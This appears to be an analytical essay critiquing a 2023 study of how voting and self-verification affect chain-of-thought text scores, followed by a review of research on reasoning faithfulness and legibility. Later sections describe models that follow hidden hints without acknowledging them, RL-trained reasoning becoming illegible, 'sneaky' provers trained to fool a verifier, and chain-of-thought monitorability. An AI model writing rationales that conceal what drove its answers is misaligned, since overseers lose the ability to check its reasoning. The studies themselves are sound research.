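These large changes all occur in rows that closely match another row. On three datasets, the text scores after self-verification are almost the same for few-shot and zero-shot prompting:

| After self-verification | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Step consistency | Source consistency | Perplexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, few-shot | 82.34 | 86.22 | 95.19 | 96.78 | 93.46 | 14.90 |
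| GSM8K, zero-shot | 67.70 | 86.24 | 95.19 | 96.78 | 93.44 | 14.90 |
| MultiArith, few-shot | 98.33 | 88.36 | 94.38 | 46.59 | 24.56 | 10.54 |
| MultiArith, zero-shot | 97.00 | 88.35 | 94.38 | 46.26 | 24.58 | 10.54 |
| MathQA, few-shot | 54.74 | 85.93 | 95.24 | 51.39 | 24.61 | 7.18 |
| MathQA, zero-shot | 52.86 | 85.93 | 95.24 | 51.40 | 24.63 | 7.19 |

After self-verification, few-shot and zero-shot prompting gave nearly the same text scores. Fourteen of the 15 pairs agree within 0.02 points, and the largest difference is 0.33, for step consistency on MultiArith. Before self-verification, the scores were very different. Step consistency on MultiArith was 7.77 with few-shot prompting and 47.54 with zero-shot, and perplexity scores on GSM8K were 9.14 with few-shot and 15.67 with zero-shot.

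On GSM8K, the few-shot and zero-shot accuracies after self-verification differ by 14.64 points, so the two sets of selected rationales must give different answers to at least one problem in seven. Sets that differ this much, and come from different prompts, would be unlikely to match on all five averages by coincidence. It also seems unlikely that self-verification simply tends to choose similar texts under both prompts, because the averages don't match on the other two datasets. On SVAMP, for example, source consistency after self-verification is 10.41 with few-shot prompting and 20.24 with zero-shot.

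A simpler explanation is that the researchers scored the same set of rationales twice on these three datasets, for instance by loading the wrong file. On GSM8K and MultiArith, the shared scores resemble the zero-shot baselines, so the few-shot rows are probably wrong. On MathQA, they resemble the few-shot baseline, so the zero-shot row is probably wrong.

The large changes may mostly reflect the difference between few-shot and zero-shot prompts. Step consistency rose by 38.82 points on few-shot MultiArith, where the few-shot and zero-shot baselines differ by 39.77. It rose by 27.90 on zero-shot MathQA, where the baselines differ by 26.07. The largest fall in faithfulness in the experiment was 2.51 points, on few-shot GSM8K, where the baselines differ by 2.15.

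The duplication remains unconfirmed. Deng and colleagues released their code and generated results, so comparing the rationales selected under the two prompts should show whether it occurred. The matching rows were in the first version of the paper and stayed the same when Deng and colleagues corrected other errors between versions. Those errors included calibration dates that fell after the submission date and an accuracy gain of 8.57 points that had been printed as 11.14.

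The following averages exclude the three settings whose self-verification rows do not fit their baselines, leaving seven. The voting column excludes the same three settings to keep the two methods comparable.

| Average change, seven settings | Voting | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.73 | +4.41 |
| Faithfulness | −0.06 | −0.51 |
| Informativeness | +0.01 | −0.56 |
| Step consistency | +0.95 | +0.45 |
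| Source consistency | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Perplexity score | −0.43 | −0.45 |

Without the suspicious rows, self-verification still lowers faithfulness and informativeness in all seven settings, by almost as much as before. But its apparent advantage in consistency depends on the gains of 38.82 and 27.90 points in those rows. When they are excluded, self-verification improves both kinds of consistency slightly less than voting does, which removes most of the support for the researchers' remark that step-level calibration is relatively good for consistency.

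Over all ten settings, self-verification seemed to raise the perplexity score slightly, while voting lowered it. Over seven of them, both methods lower it by nearly the same amount. Their effects are also close in individual settings, such as zero-shot GSM8K (−0.77 and −0.72) and few-shot SVAMP (−0.42 and −0.43). This suggests that the drop has a cause common to both methods, whereas the falls in faithfulness and informativeness seem specific to self-verification.

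The suspicious rows also affect the comparison between prompts. Over all settings, self-verification lowers faithfulness by 0.74 points with few-shot prompting and by 0.37 with zero-shot. Without the three rows, it lowers faithfulness by 0.35 points with few-shot and by 0.64 with zero-shot, so the experiment can't show which kind of prompt makes the loss larger.

### Consistency before calibration

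The consistency counts are hard to interpret for another reason. Before any calibration, step consistency on the arithmetic datasets ran from 7.77 to 97.94:

| Step consistency of a single path | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.94 | 97.30 |
| SVAMP | 30.57 | 31.71 |
| MultiArith | 7.77 | 47.54 |
| MathQA | 49.57 | 23.50 |

Neither kind of prompt is consistently better, since few-shot prompting scores higher on MathQA but far lower on MultiArith. Its very low score on MultiArith probably reflects phrasing or the way the program split the text into steps, not real contradictions.

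The direction of change also depends more on the dataset than on the calibration method. Voting and self-verification moved step consistency in the same direction in all ten settings, including those with CSQA. The ten arithmetic comparisons in which step consistency rose were all four on SVAMP, all four on MathQA and two on MultiArith. None were on GSM8K, where the scores were already close to the maximum. Deng and colleagues think the methods improve consistency because self-verification checks intermediate answers and voting considers all the paths, but this would not explain why both lower it on GSM8K.

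### No confidence intervals

The paper reports no confidence intervals, repeated runs or measure of how much the text scores vary between problems. Some of the accuracy gains are small. On MultiArith, which has 600 problems, self-verification raised accuracy from 97.67 to 98.33 percent, or four more correct answers. Even if no other answers changed, the two-sided probability of four changes all going in the same direction by chance is 0.125.

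To judge whether the changes in the text scores could be chance, a reader would need to know how much they vary between rationales. SVAMP has 1,000 problems, so if self-verification changed the faithfulness of individual rationales there with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average change would be 3/√1000, or about 0.095. The observed fall of 0.47 would then be about five standard errors from zero. Voting's fall of 0.13 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero if its changes had the same spread. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be 0.32, and even the fall of 0.47 could easily be chance.

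Faithfulness fell after self-verification in all seven settings whose results are not suspicious. If self-verification had no effect and the settings were independent, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The settings are not fully independent, because the few-shot and zero-shot settings for a dataset use the same problems. It still seems fairly certain that self-verification lowers faithfulness for this model, but the size of the effect in any one setting is uncertain. There is no good evidence that voting affects faithfulness or informativeness.

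### Irrelevant worked examples

When the prompts were bad enough, calibration raised faithfulness instead of lowering it. Deng and colleagues repeated the few-shot experiment on SVAMP and MultiArith with incoherent and with irrelevant worked examples, such as the one about Patricia growing her hair. They report accuracy, faithfulness and informativeness for these prompts, but not consistency or perplexity. The table shows the results with the irrelevant examples.

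| Irrelevant examples | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, single path | 29.5 | 73.6 | 88.69 |
| Voting | 43.93 | 75.12 | 89.78 |
| Self-verification | 66.6 | 78.6 | 91.22 |
| MultiArith, single path | 23.0 | 71.0 | 86.53 |
| Voting | 40.73 | 73.53 | 87.87 |
| Self-verification | 75.0 | 78.57 | 90.26 |

Self-verification raised faithfulness by 5.0 points on SVAMP and 7.57 on MultiArith, gains about ten times as large as its usual losses. It also raised informativeness, by 2.53 and 3.73 points. Voting raised both scores by smaller amounts. Self-verification also improved accuracy more than voting did on both datasets.

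A likely reason is that the candidates now differed in subject as well as wording. Some paths may have followed the example about Patricia's hair in the prompt and ignored the question. Such paths rarely reach the right answer and have little in common with the source, so selecting for right answers also removes badly grounded text. If rationales on the right subject had an average faithfulness of 87 and the others 65, the rise from 73.6 to 78.6 on SVAMP would mean that the share on the right subject had grown from 39 to 62 percent. With normal prompts, nearly all the candidates are about the right problem, so calibration can't raise faithfulness in this way.

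With incoherent examples, self-verification still lowered both faithfulness and informativeness. On SVAMP, it lowered faithfulness by 0.26 points and informativeness by 0.63, while raising accuracy from 75.4 percent for a single path to 83.3 percent. On MultiArith, the two scores fell by 0.85 and 0.96. The incoherent examples still concern the right kind of problem, so the model probably stayed on topic.

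Deng and colleagues conclude that step-level calibration is robust to poor prompts, perhaps because it divides the task into subtasks simple enough for the prompt to matter less. With irrelevant examples, self-verification did much better than voting but was still less accurate than a single zero-shot path, which uses no examples. It reached an accuracy of 66.6 percent on SVAMP and 75.0 on MultiArith, compared with 72.80 and 87.00 for the zero-shot path. Its faithfulness scores were also about 9 to 11 points lower than those of the zero-shot paths.

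### Combined scores and other models

Deng and colleagues also varied α, the weight their combined score gives to votes rather than checked steps. Accuracy peaked between the two thresholds in eight of the ten settings, which they take as support for combining the methods. They plotted only accuracy against α and don't report how the text scores changed, although α affects which rationale the method selects. We therefore can't tell from the data whether some weight keeps the accuracy gain without the loss of faithfulness, or whether using step checks only to break ties within the majority answer would improve the text.

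The two exceptions are few-shot SVAMP and zero-shot MathQA, where no combination beat self-verification alone, according to the discussion of the plot. But in a separate comparison of models, the combined method has an accuracy of 86.80 percent on few-shot SVAMP, one point higher than self-verification alone, with no value given for α. At least one of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete.

That comparison of models also covers accuracy only. It adds two older OpenAI models, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, whose results come from the original self-verification paper. Voting helped GPT-3.5-turbo less than the older models on all four datasets compared. On GSM8K, for example, it added 9.56 and 17.19 points for the older models and 6.90 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Deng and colleagues say that self-verification also helped the newest model less, but their figures are mixed. On SVAMP, it added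 7.60 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.54 and 1.12 for the older models. The text scores can't be compared across models because they all come from GPT-3.5-turbo.

A brief search by the paper's title, authors and code repository found no repetition of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Studies that use other measures would be hard to compare with it. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) describe the field's criteria as "highly unstandardized" and propose four broad categories: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. The faithfulness and informativeness scores would fall under groundedness, so the clearest losses in the 2023 experiment concern only one of the four categories.

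## Why can the text scores fall when accuracy rises?

A common explanation for the lower text scores is that calibration selects a path by its final answer, or by checks on its steps, without using the text scores. Paths with the same answer can differ a good deal in text quality, so on this explanation the text gets worse.

Selecting rationales without regard to their text scores doesn't lower the expected score, however much the scores vary. A random pick will usually be worse than the best of ten rationales, but Deng and colleagues compared the calibrated rationales with a single uncalibrated path. For the average to fall, the selection rule has to favour lower-scoring text, even if unintentionally.

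### The selection identity

A short piece of algebra makes this exact. Suppose a model has sampled N paths for a question. Path i has the text score fᵢ, the average of the N scores is f̄, and the calibration method shows path i with probability wᵢ. These probabilities add up to 1. Compared with showing one of the N paths at random, the expected change in the score is

Σ wᵢfᵢ − f̄ = Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)(fᵢ − f̄).

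Since f̄ = Σ fᵢ/N, the left side equals Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)fᵢ. The differences wᵢ − 1/N sum to 0, so subtracting the constant f̄ from every fᵢ leaves this sum unchanged and gives the right side.

The right side is N times the covariance between a path's chance of selection and its text score. It is negative only if paths more likely to be selected tend to have lower scores. It is 0 if the chance of selection is unrelated to the score.

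In the Leah example, voting returns 39. Choosing at random between the sound path and the lucky path gives each a weight of 1/2, and the slip path has a weight of 0. The table shows three sets of invented faithfulness scores.

| Sound path | Slip path | Lucky path | Average of all three | Average after voting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.835 | −0.015 |
| 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0 |
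| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.865 | +0.015 |

For the first row, the identity gives (1/6)(0) + (−1/3)(0.03) + (1/6)(−0.03) = −0.015. Both premises of the common explanation are true in every row, and voting raises the chance of a right answer from 2/3 to 1, but the score can still fall, stay the same or rise.

When a vote is followed by a random choice among the winning paths, the identity simplifies. If p is the share of paths with the winning answer, the change is (1 − p) times the difference between the average score of the winning paths and that of the others. If eight of ten paths agree and their texts score 1 point lower than the rest, the score falls by only 0.2 points. Voting can therefore leave the averages almost unchanged even if right and wrong answers have somewhat different texts.

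### How many rationales changed?

Dataset averages also understate the change on affected questions, since only questions whose displayed path changes can move the average. Suppose the uncalibrated path is one of the ten samples and calibration replaces it on 15 percent of the questions. If the new texts score 3.4 points lower on average, the dataset average falls by 0.15 × 3.4 = 0.51 points. This equals the average fall in faithfulness after self-verification in the seven settings without suspicious rows. A fall of 10.2 points on 5 percent of the questions, or about 1 point on half of them, would produce the same figure.

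The accuracy figures put a loose upper limit on the average fall in faithfulness per changed rationale. On zero-shot SVAMP, self-verification raised accuracy by 8.40 points, so it must have changed the answer, and with it the path, on at least 8.4 percent of the questions. Faithfulness fell by 0.54 points overall. The average fall per changed rationale was therefore between 0.54 points, if every path changed, and about 6.4 points, if only 8.4 percent did.

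In the five arithmetic settings without suspicious rows, the falls in faithfulness after self-verification have the same order as the accuracy gains:

| Setting | Accuracy gain, self-verification | Faithfulness, self-verification | Accuracy gain, voting | Faithfulness, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA, few-shot | 1.91 | −0.06 | 1.64 | −0.06 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot | 4.85 | −0.34 | 8.57 | +0.12 |
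| SVAMP, few-shot | 7.60 | −0.47 | 6.20 | −0.13 |
| SVAMP, zero-shot | 8.40 | −0.54 | 9.20 | −0.06 |
| MultiArith, zero-shot | 10.00 | −0.97 | 10.00 | −0.14 |

With only five settings, a pattern like this is easy to find after the fact. It does fit the dilution calculation, because a larger accuracy gain means that more displayed paths changed. But voting achieved similar gains without a similar loss in text scores, so replacing wrong answers with right ones can't be the whole cause.

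### Different texts for the same answer

On zero-shot MultiArith, voting and self-verification both reached 97.00 percent accuracy, so they must have given the same correct answer on at least 94 percent of the same questions. Yet faithfulness was 0.83 points lower after self-verification than after voting. If the whole difference came from the remaining 6 percent or fewer, the two sets of texts would have to differ by an average of at least 13.8 points on those questions. For informativeness, they would have to differ by at least 15.7 points, nearly twice the 8.38 points by which irrelevant worked examples lowered the single-path average on the same dataset.

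A gap that large is implausible. Most of the difference must have come from cases where the two methods gave the same correct answer but the scored texts differed.

This is a problem for the first premise. A method that ranks only answers does not favor one path over another with the same answer. Always showing the first matching path does not introduce a bias either, because the order of independent samples is unrelated to their scores. The backward check of Weng and colleagues examines the conclusion, so by itself it should lower faithfulness no more than voting does when the two agree on the answer.

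Perhaps Deng and colleagues' program did evaluate the steps, as they describe, or broke ties by some feature of the text. Or the program may have altered the texts before scoring them. The paper's formulation cuts paths off at a maximum number of steps, and if the program did this only to the self-verified rationales, their scores would differ without any selection effect. The released results could show whether the texts were altered, since a selected rationale should appear word for word among the ten samples.

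### Rival explanations and their predictions

Each candidate explanation implies something different about voting, self-verification and the prompts with irrelevant examples.

| Explanation | Voting | Self-verification | Irrelevant examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration selects more complex paths | Faithfulness and informativeness fall | The same fall | A fall here too |
| Longer paths give more pairs to compare | Step consistency falls | Step consistency falls | No effect on faithfulness |
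| Selected paths differ in style from the reference rationale | Little change, since the majority's solutions are typical | A fall, if the checks favour unusual solutions | A rise, as off-topic paths drop out |
| The checks favour explicit arithmetic | No effect | A fall on arithmetic but not on CSQA | No clear rise |
| The uncalibrated path came from greedy decoding | A small shift | The same shift | A small shift |

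The first explanation comes from Deng and colleagues, who suggest that calibration concentrates on accuracy and that its more complex rationales match the source less well. Their evidence for this complexity is the lower perplexity score, and they do not report path lengths, which could confirm it. They also describe the rationales as "generated from multiple paths", but both methods only select one of the paths.

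If "complex" means long, the perplexity score should tend to rise and step consistency should tend to fall, as they do in longer texts, but the opposite happened in all four comparisons on SVAMP. If "complex" means having more numbers and equations, the lower perplexity score makes sense. But voting lowered that score almost as much as self-verification did and left faithfulness nearly unchanged, so this kind of complexity doesn't seem to reduce faithfulness much. Both methods also raised faithfulness with the irrelevant examples, which contradicts the prediction too.

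Self-verification could favour longer paths because the combined formula divides the number of correct steps by a fixed maximum, which was 3 for arithmetic. A two-step path can get at most two thirds of the available points, even if both steps are right. This would apply only if the program actually counted steps, and it would give a six-step path no advantage over a three-step one.

The growing number of pairs can affect only the consistency scores, so it doesn't explain why faithfulness and informativeness fall. By this explanation, step consistency should also fall wherever calibration selects longer paths, but it rose in most of the arithmetic comparisons.

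Distance from a reference rationale could lower the scores only if Deng and colleagues compared the rationales with reference solutions rather than with the problem statements. In that case, more correct answers should raise faithfulness, so the difference in style would have to outweigh a ten-point accuracy gain on zero-shot MultiArith. The datasets don't clearly support this explanation. GPT-4 wrote the solutions for every dataset except GSM8K, so departing from its style could lower scores on the other datasets but not on GSM8K. Scores did fall less on zero-shot GSM8K than on SVAMP and zero-shot MultiArith, but they fell even less on few-shot MathQA, which also has GPT-4 solutions.

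A bias toward explicit arithmetic is a more plausible explanation. A step such as "74 − 35 = 39" is easy to check and contains two numbers that are not in the problem statement, so a step checker might favour text that aligns poorly with the problem. Voting has no such bias, which would explain the difference between the methods. But self-verification also lowered faithfulness on CSQA, by 0.51 and 0.71 points, about as much as on SVAMP. Commonsense questions rarely involve calculation, so the bias could explain at most part of the pattern.

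### The uncalibrated path

The last explanation in the table concerns the starting point of the comparison. If f₀ is the score of the uncalibrated path, the total change is

Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)(fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − f₀).

When the uncalibrated path is chosen at random from the ten samples, the second term averages 0. When it comes from greedy decoding, the second term is the difference between sampled and greedy text, which is unrelated to selection. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 sometimes picks less probable tokens, so it could plausibly lower the perplexity score.

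The second term is the same for both methods, so subtracting one method's change from the other's removes it. Over the seven settings without suspicious rows, self-verification lowered faithfulness by 0.45 points more than voting did and informativeness by 0.57 points more. The choice of starting path cannot explain these differences. The two methods' changes in perplexity score differ by only 0.03 points, so the starting path could account for almost all of the fall in that score.

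On zero-shot MathQA, voting changed accuracy by 0.06 points and no text score by more than 0.16. If the uncalibrated path had been a separate greedy one, it would have differed from the voted path on nearly every question, and the perplexity score would probably have changed. The near-identical figures suggest that the uncalibrated path was instead one of the ten samples and that voting returned it almost every time, at least in this setting.

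Removing a few unusual texts could also lower the perplexity score, because very predictable texts raise its average so much. Suppose 5 percent of the uncalibrated rationales are repetitive failures with a score of 30 and the rest have a score of 9, for an average of 10.05. Replacing the failures with ordinary rationales would improve the texts but lower the average to 9, a slightly larger fall than the 0.94 points that voting produced on zero-shot CSQA. Comparing the medians before and after calibration would help test this, since a few extreme scores hardly affect a median.

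With irrelevant examples, the covariance in the identity is positive, because off-topic paths tend to have both wrong answers and low text scores. Off-topic paths that copy the same worked example can produce the same answer and win a vote, but a check against the actual problem would tend to reject that answer. This may be why self-verification gained more than voting.

### Consistency on commonsense questions

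Step consistency fell on CSQA but mostly rose on arithmetic, which Deng and colleagues attribute to differences between the tasks. They argue that a correct commonsense statement may be irrelevant or redundant, so correct steps need not form a coherent path. In arithmetic, they say, every correct intermediate result contributes to the answer, which "almost guarantee[s]" a consistent path.

Irrelevant or redundant statements shouldn't directly lower the score, because it measures contradiction. An irrelevant truth is neutral towards the other steps, and a redundant one follows from them. Extra statements could still lower the score indirectly by adding pairs of statements that might be wrongly marked as contradictory. Step consistency should then fall more than source consistency. After self-verification, it did so with few-shot prompts (by 2.80 points against 1.49) but not with zero-shot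 prompts (by 0.45 against 0.61).

Voting also lowered step consistency on CSQA, by 0.53 and 0.73 points, although it doesn't check individual steps. Self-verification probably didn't select for correct intermediate statements on CSQA either, since it only repeated a one-step check there.

The claim about arithmetic does not hold on GSM8K, where step consistency fell in all four comparisons. Scores there were already high before calibration, which limits how far they could rise but doesn't explain why they fell. By the selection identity, a neutral rule would leave a high average unchanged.

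The experiment used only one commonsense dataset, CSQA, and has no confidence intervals, so it can't show whether the falls are due to commonsense questions in general or to something peculiar to CSQA. Three of the four falls in step consistency on CSQA were smaller than one point.

### Training on right answers

Selection changes only the weights wᵢ in the identity. It picks from ten samples the model has already written, so the displayed rationale never scores lower than the worst of them. Training a model on answer correctness can push scores below that minimum, because it changes the model and therefore the scores fᵢ of the paths it writes.

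In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, they were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

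The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions from before the training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The decline was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to catch errors.

Kirchner and colleagues call this property legibility, meaning that reasoning is clear and easy to check. Such a decline in legibility could occur without lowering the text scores. A rationale that solves the problem three times repeats itself, which raises its perplexity score, and each new attempt can stay as close to the problem as the first.

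To limit the loss, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model alternated between two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier rated highly. The verifier learned to reject the wrong solutions, which made it harder for the larger model to get high ratings without sound reasoning.

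After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before the training, and the model's accuracy was much higher than at the start. It was still lower than the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Legibility was poor when the verifier was as large as the main model or had only a ten-thousandth of its training compute.

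These results date from 2024, and later experiments have found milder or mixed effects. When Pham and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the share of faithful steps fell for two of their models and rose slightly for a third. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a research project from autumn 2025, trained two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on math problems. At lower sampling temperatures, the models usually produced few abnormal outputs. At a temperature of 1.5, with an added reward for varied output, several training runs kept or improved their accuracy on GSM8K while the text filled with meaningless tokens. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the added reward almost eliminated the effect.

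Even in the garbled texts, the calculations that led to the answer remained readable. In one, a model correctly worked out that a girl needs seven weeks of babysitting to pay for a phone, with fragments of code and several foreign scripts scattered among the sentences. The project's write-up acknowledges that the findings come from models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters under partly unrealistic training conditions, so they may not carry over to large models.

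*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (how well a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output). The garbled solutions had low legibility but apparently good coverage.

The same project also produced the reverse when it trained a model to write answers of about 50 tokens, rewarding it for hitting that length as well as for being right. By the end of training, the model mostly did no useful calculation. When asked by how many meters one runner beats another, it wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then gave a wrong result. Such text is easy to read and stays close to the problem, so it could get a good faithfulness score without containing any working.

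Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that other models increasingly use these texts, for example to monitor a system or to train a smaller one. Text that helps a model may be hard for a person to follow, and vice versa.

If training has already damaged a model's reasoning text, all ten sampled paths will tend to show the damage. The uncalibrated path will show it too, so comparing text scores before and after calibration would not reveal it.

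## Does the printed rationale show how the calibrated answer was reached?

A rationale printed beside a calibrated answer can mislead the reader in two ways. It may misrepresent how the model reached the answer on that one reasoning path, and it omits how the calibrated answer was chosen among the paths. The text scores don't detect either problem.

### Faithful, grounded and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. Faithfulness in this sense is causal, and it differs from grounding faithfulness, which is closeness to a source text. A rationale can have any of these three properties without the others.

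Suppose someone adds a note to the Leah problem saying that the answer key gives 39, and the model copies that number before writing out the sound reasoning path. The rationale is convincing and well grounded, since every step agrees with the problem, but it is not causally faithful, because the model did not use those steps to reach its answer.

Now suppose there is no note and the model misreads 42 as 52. It writes that the sisters had 32 + 52 = 84 chocolates and that eating 35 leaves 49. This rationale contradicts the problem, so it is poorly grounded. But it reports the calculation that led to the wrong answer, which would help someone find out what went wrong.

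Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't test an explanation's faithfulness by judging its quality, because they can't see the model's reasoning process and can only judge whether the explanation looks right. They also argue against testing faithfulness with correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should be just as faithful as one of a right prediction. By this standard, the human ratings that Golovneva and colleagues collected don't measure causal faithfulness, and neither would a comparison with GPT-4's reference solutions.

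Jacovi and Goldberg would also rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input than whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two don't match. How to measure the degree of faithfulness is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can't observe the decision process directly and rely on proxies, which can lead to different conclusions.

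### Early answers and planted mistakes

Most of these proxies involve changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut rationales off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer is the same with no steps, one step and all of them, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the rationale. They call such reasoning post-hoc.

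In another test, they had a language model add a mistake to one step, and let the tested model continue from there. One problem says that 30 percent of a population own a TV and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. With the 24 changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. The written steps clearly influenced this answer.

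The researchers ran both tests on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. The scores in the next table are 0 if the answer never changes and higher if the answer depends more on the text.

| Task | Early answering | Planted mistakes | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
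| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model hardly needed a rationale, and changing it made little difference. On LogiQA, the rationale changed many answers but improved accuracy by only about one point, so a rationale can influence an answer without making it better. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

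An answer that survives these changes doesn't prove that the rationale is false. A model might work out 74 − 35 internally before it writes the subtraction down. The text would then be post-hoc but still describe the calculation the model used. Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. They couldn't independently observe the model's real process, so they couldn't say how much weight each test deserves.

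*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also truncates each reasoning path, but then has the model complete it again and gives a vote more weight if the same answer recurs. Recurrence predicted correctness better than existing signals. Lanham and colleagues would treat an unchanged answer after a cut as a hint that the later steps didn't matter. The two readings are compatible, since a model will tend to be right on an easy problem and also keep its answer after a cut. The cuts also differ, because a model that completes the path can redo the missing work, which it can't do if it has to answer at once.

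### Hidden hints

Researchers can also add a hint to a question and check whether the rationale mentions it. If the model chooses one option without the hint but switches to the hinted option with it, the hint probably caused the switch. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using prompts that favoured certain options, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it.

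Models trained to write long reasoning do better on this test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mentioned such cues significantly more often than earlier models, but warned that this doesn't make them highly faithful. In another 2025 study, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, when hints had influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

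In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on the method used to detect acknowledgement. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

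These models write a long thinking text and then a shorter answer text. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of what influenced the model in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the answer texts. A system that prints only the answer text would therefore leave out most of these acknowledgements.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint is different from misreporting the reasoning. A short text can't list every influence on an answer, so a rationale may be incomplete without being false. Their hint tests on three small models classified at least 80 percent of the cases as unfaithful. They then replaced those rationales with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one, so the text had influenced some of the answers.

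They measured the hint's direct effect on the answer separately from its effect through the rationale. For the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the rationale that the model had written without it. For the effect through the rationale, they left the hint out and inserted the rationale that the model had written with the hint present. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the new rationale. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the effect through the rationale is 0.35.

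When the hint was the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, its effect through the text was reliably above zero for all three models on all three tasks, although the rationales didn't mention the professor. This is good evidence that such rationales influence the answer. But they don't show a reader why the model chose the option, because they pass on the hint's influence without revealing it. The automatic judge that looked for mentions was poor, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, but the tests that altered the reasoning gave similar results when the researchers kept only rationales without any hint words.

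Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k rationales mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one of the small models. They take the rise as a sign that the rationales are incomplete, since the model can mention the hint but often doesn't. For a system that prints a single rationale, the average share of rationales that mention the hint matters more than the chance that one of several does.

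### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, combined voting with a test of causal faithfulness. He gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and sampled 1, 5 and 20 paths per problem at a temperature of 0.7. He also asked for a direct answer at a temperature of 0, with only a number and no reasoning. A path counts as faithful if its answer differs from the direct answer, and the faithfulness score is the share of faithful paths. This is the early-answering test with the whole rationale removed.

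| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 paths | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model. He suggests that voting makes GPT-5.2 more accurate by drawing on its good intuitions, and that Claude "overthinks" and abandons correct answers when it has to produce several paths.

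The sampling procedure rules this out. The model writes every path from the same prompt, without seeing the other paths or knowing how many there will be. Let q be the chance that a path's answer differs from the direct answer A₀. Then

E[(1/N) Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ ≠ A₀]] = q

for every N. More paths give a more precise estimate of q, but they can't change it. With 100 problems, Claude's jump from 0.270 to 0.891 is about eleven standard errors, so it isn't chance either. Something other than the number of paths must have changed between the two conditions. The small changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini fit the expected result, which is no effect.

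Mehta can't have calculated a score for having at least one faithful path among N. Such a score would rise with N, but Claude's fell from 0.891 to 0.661 between 5 and 20 paths.

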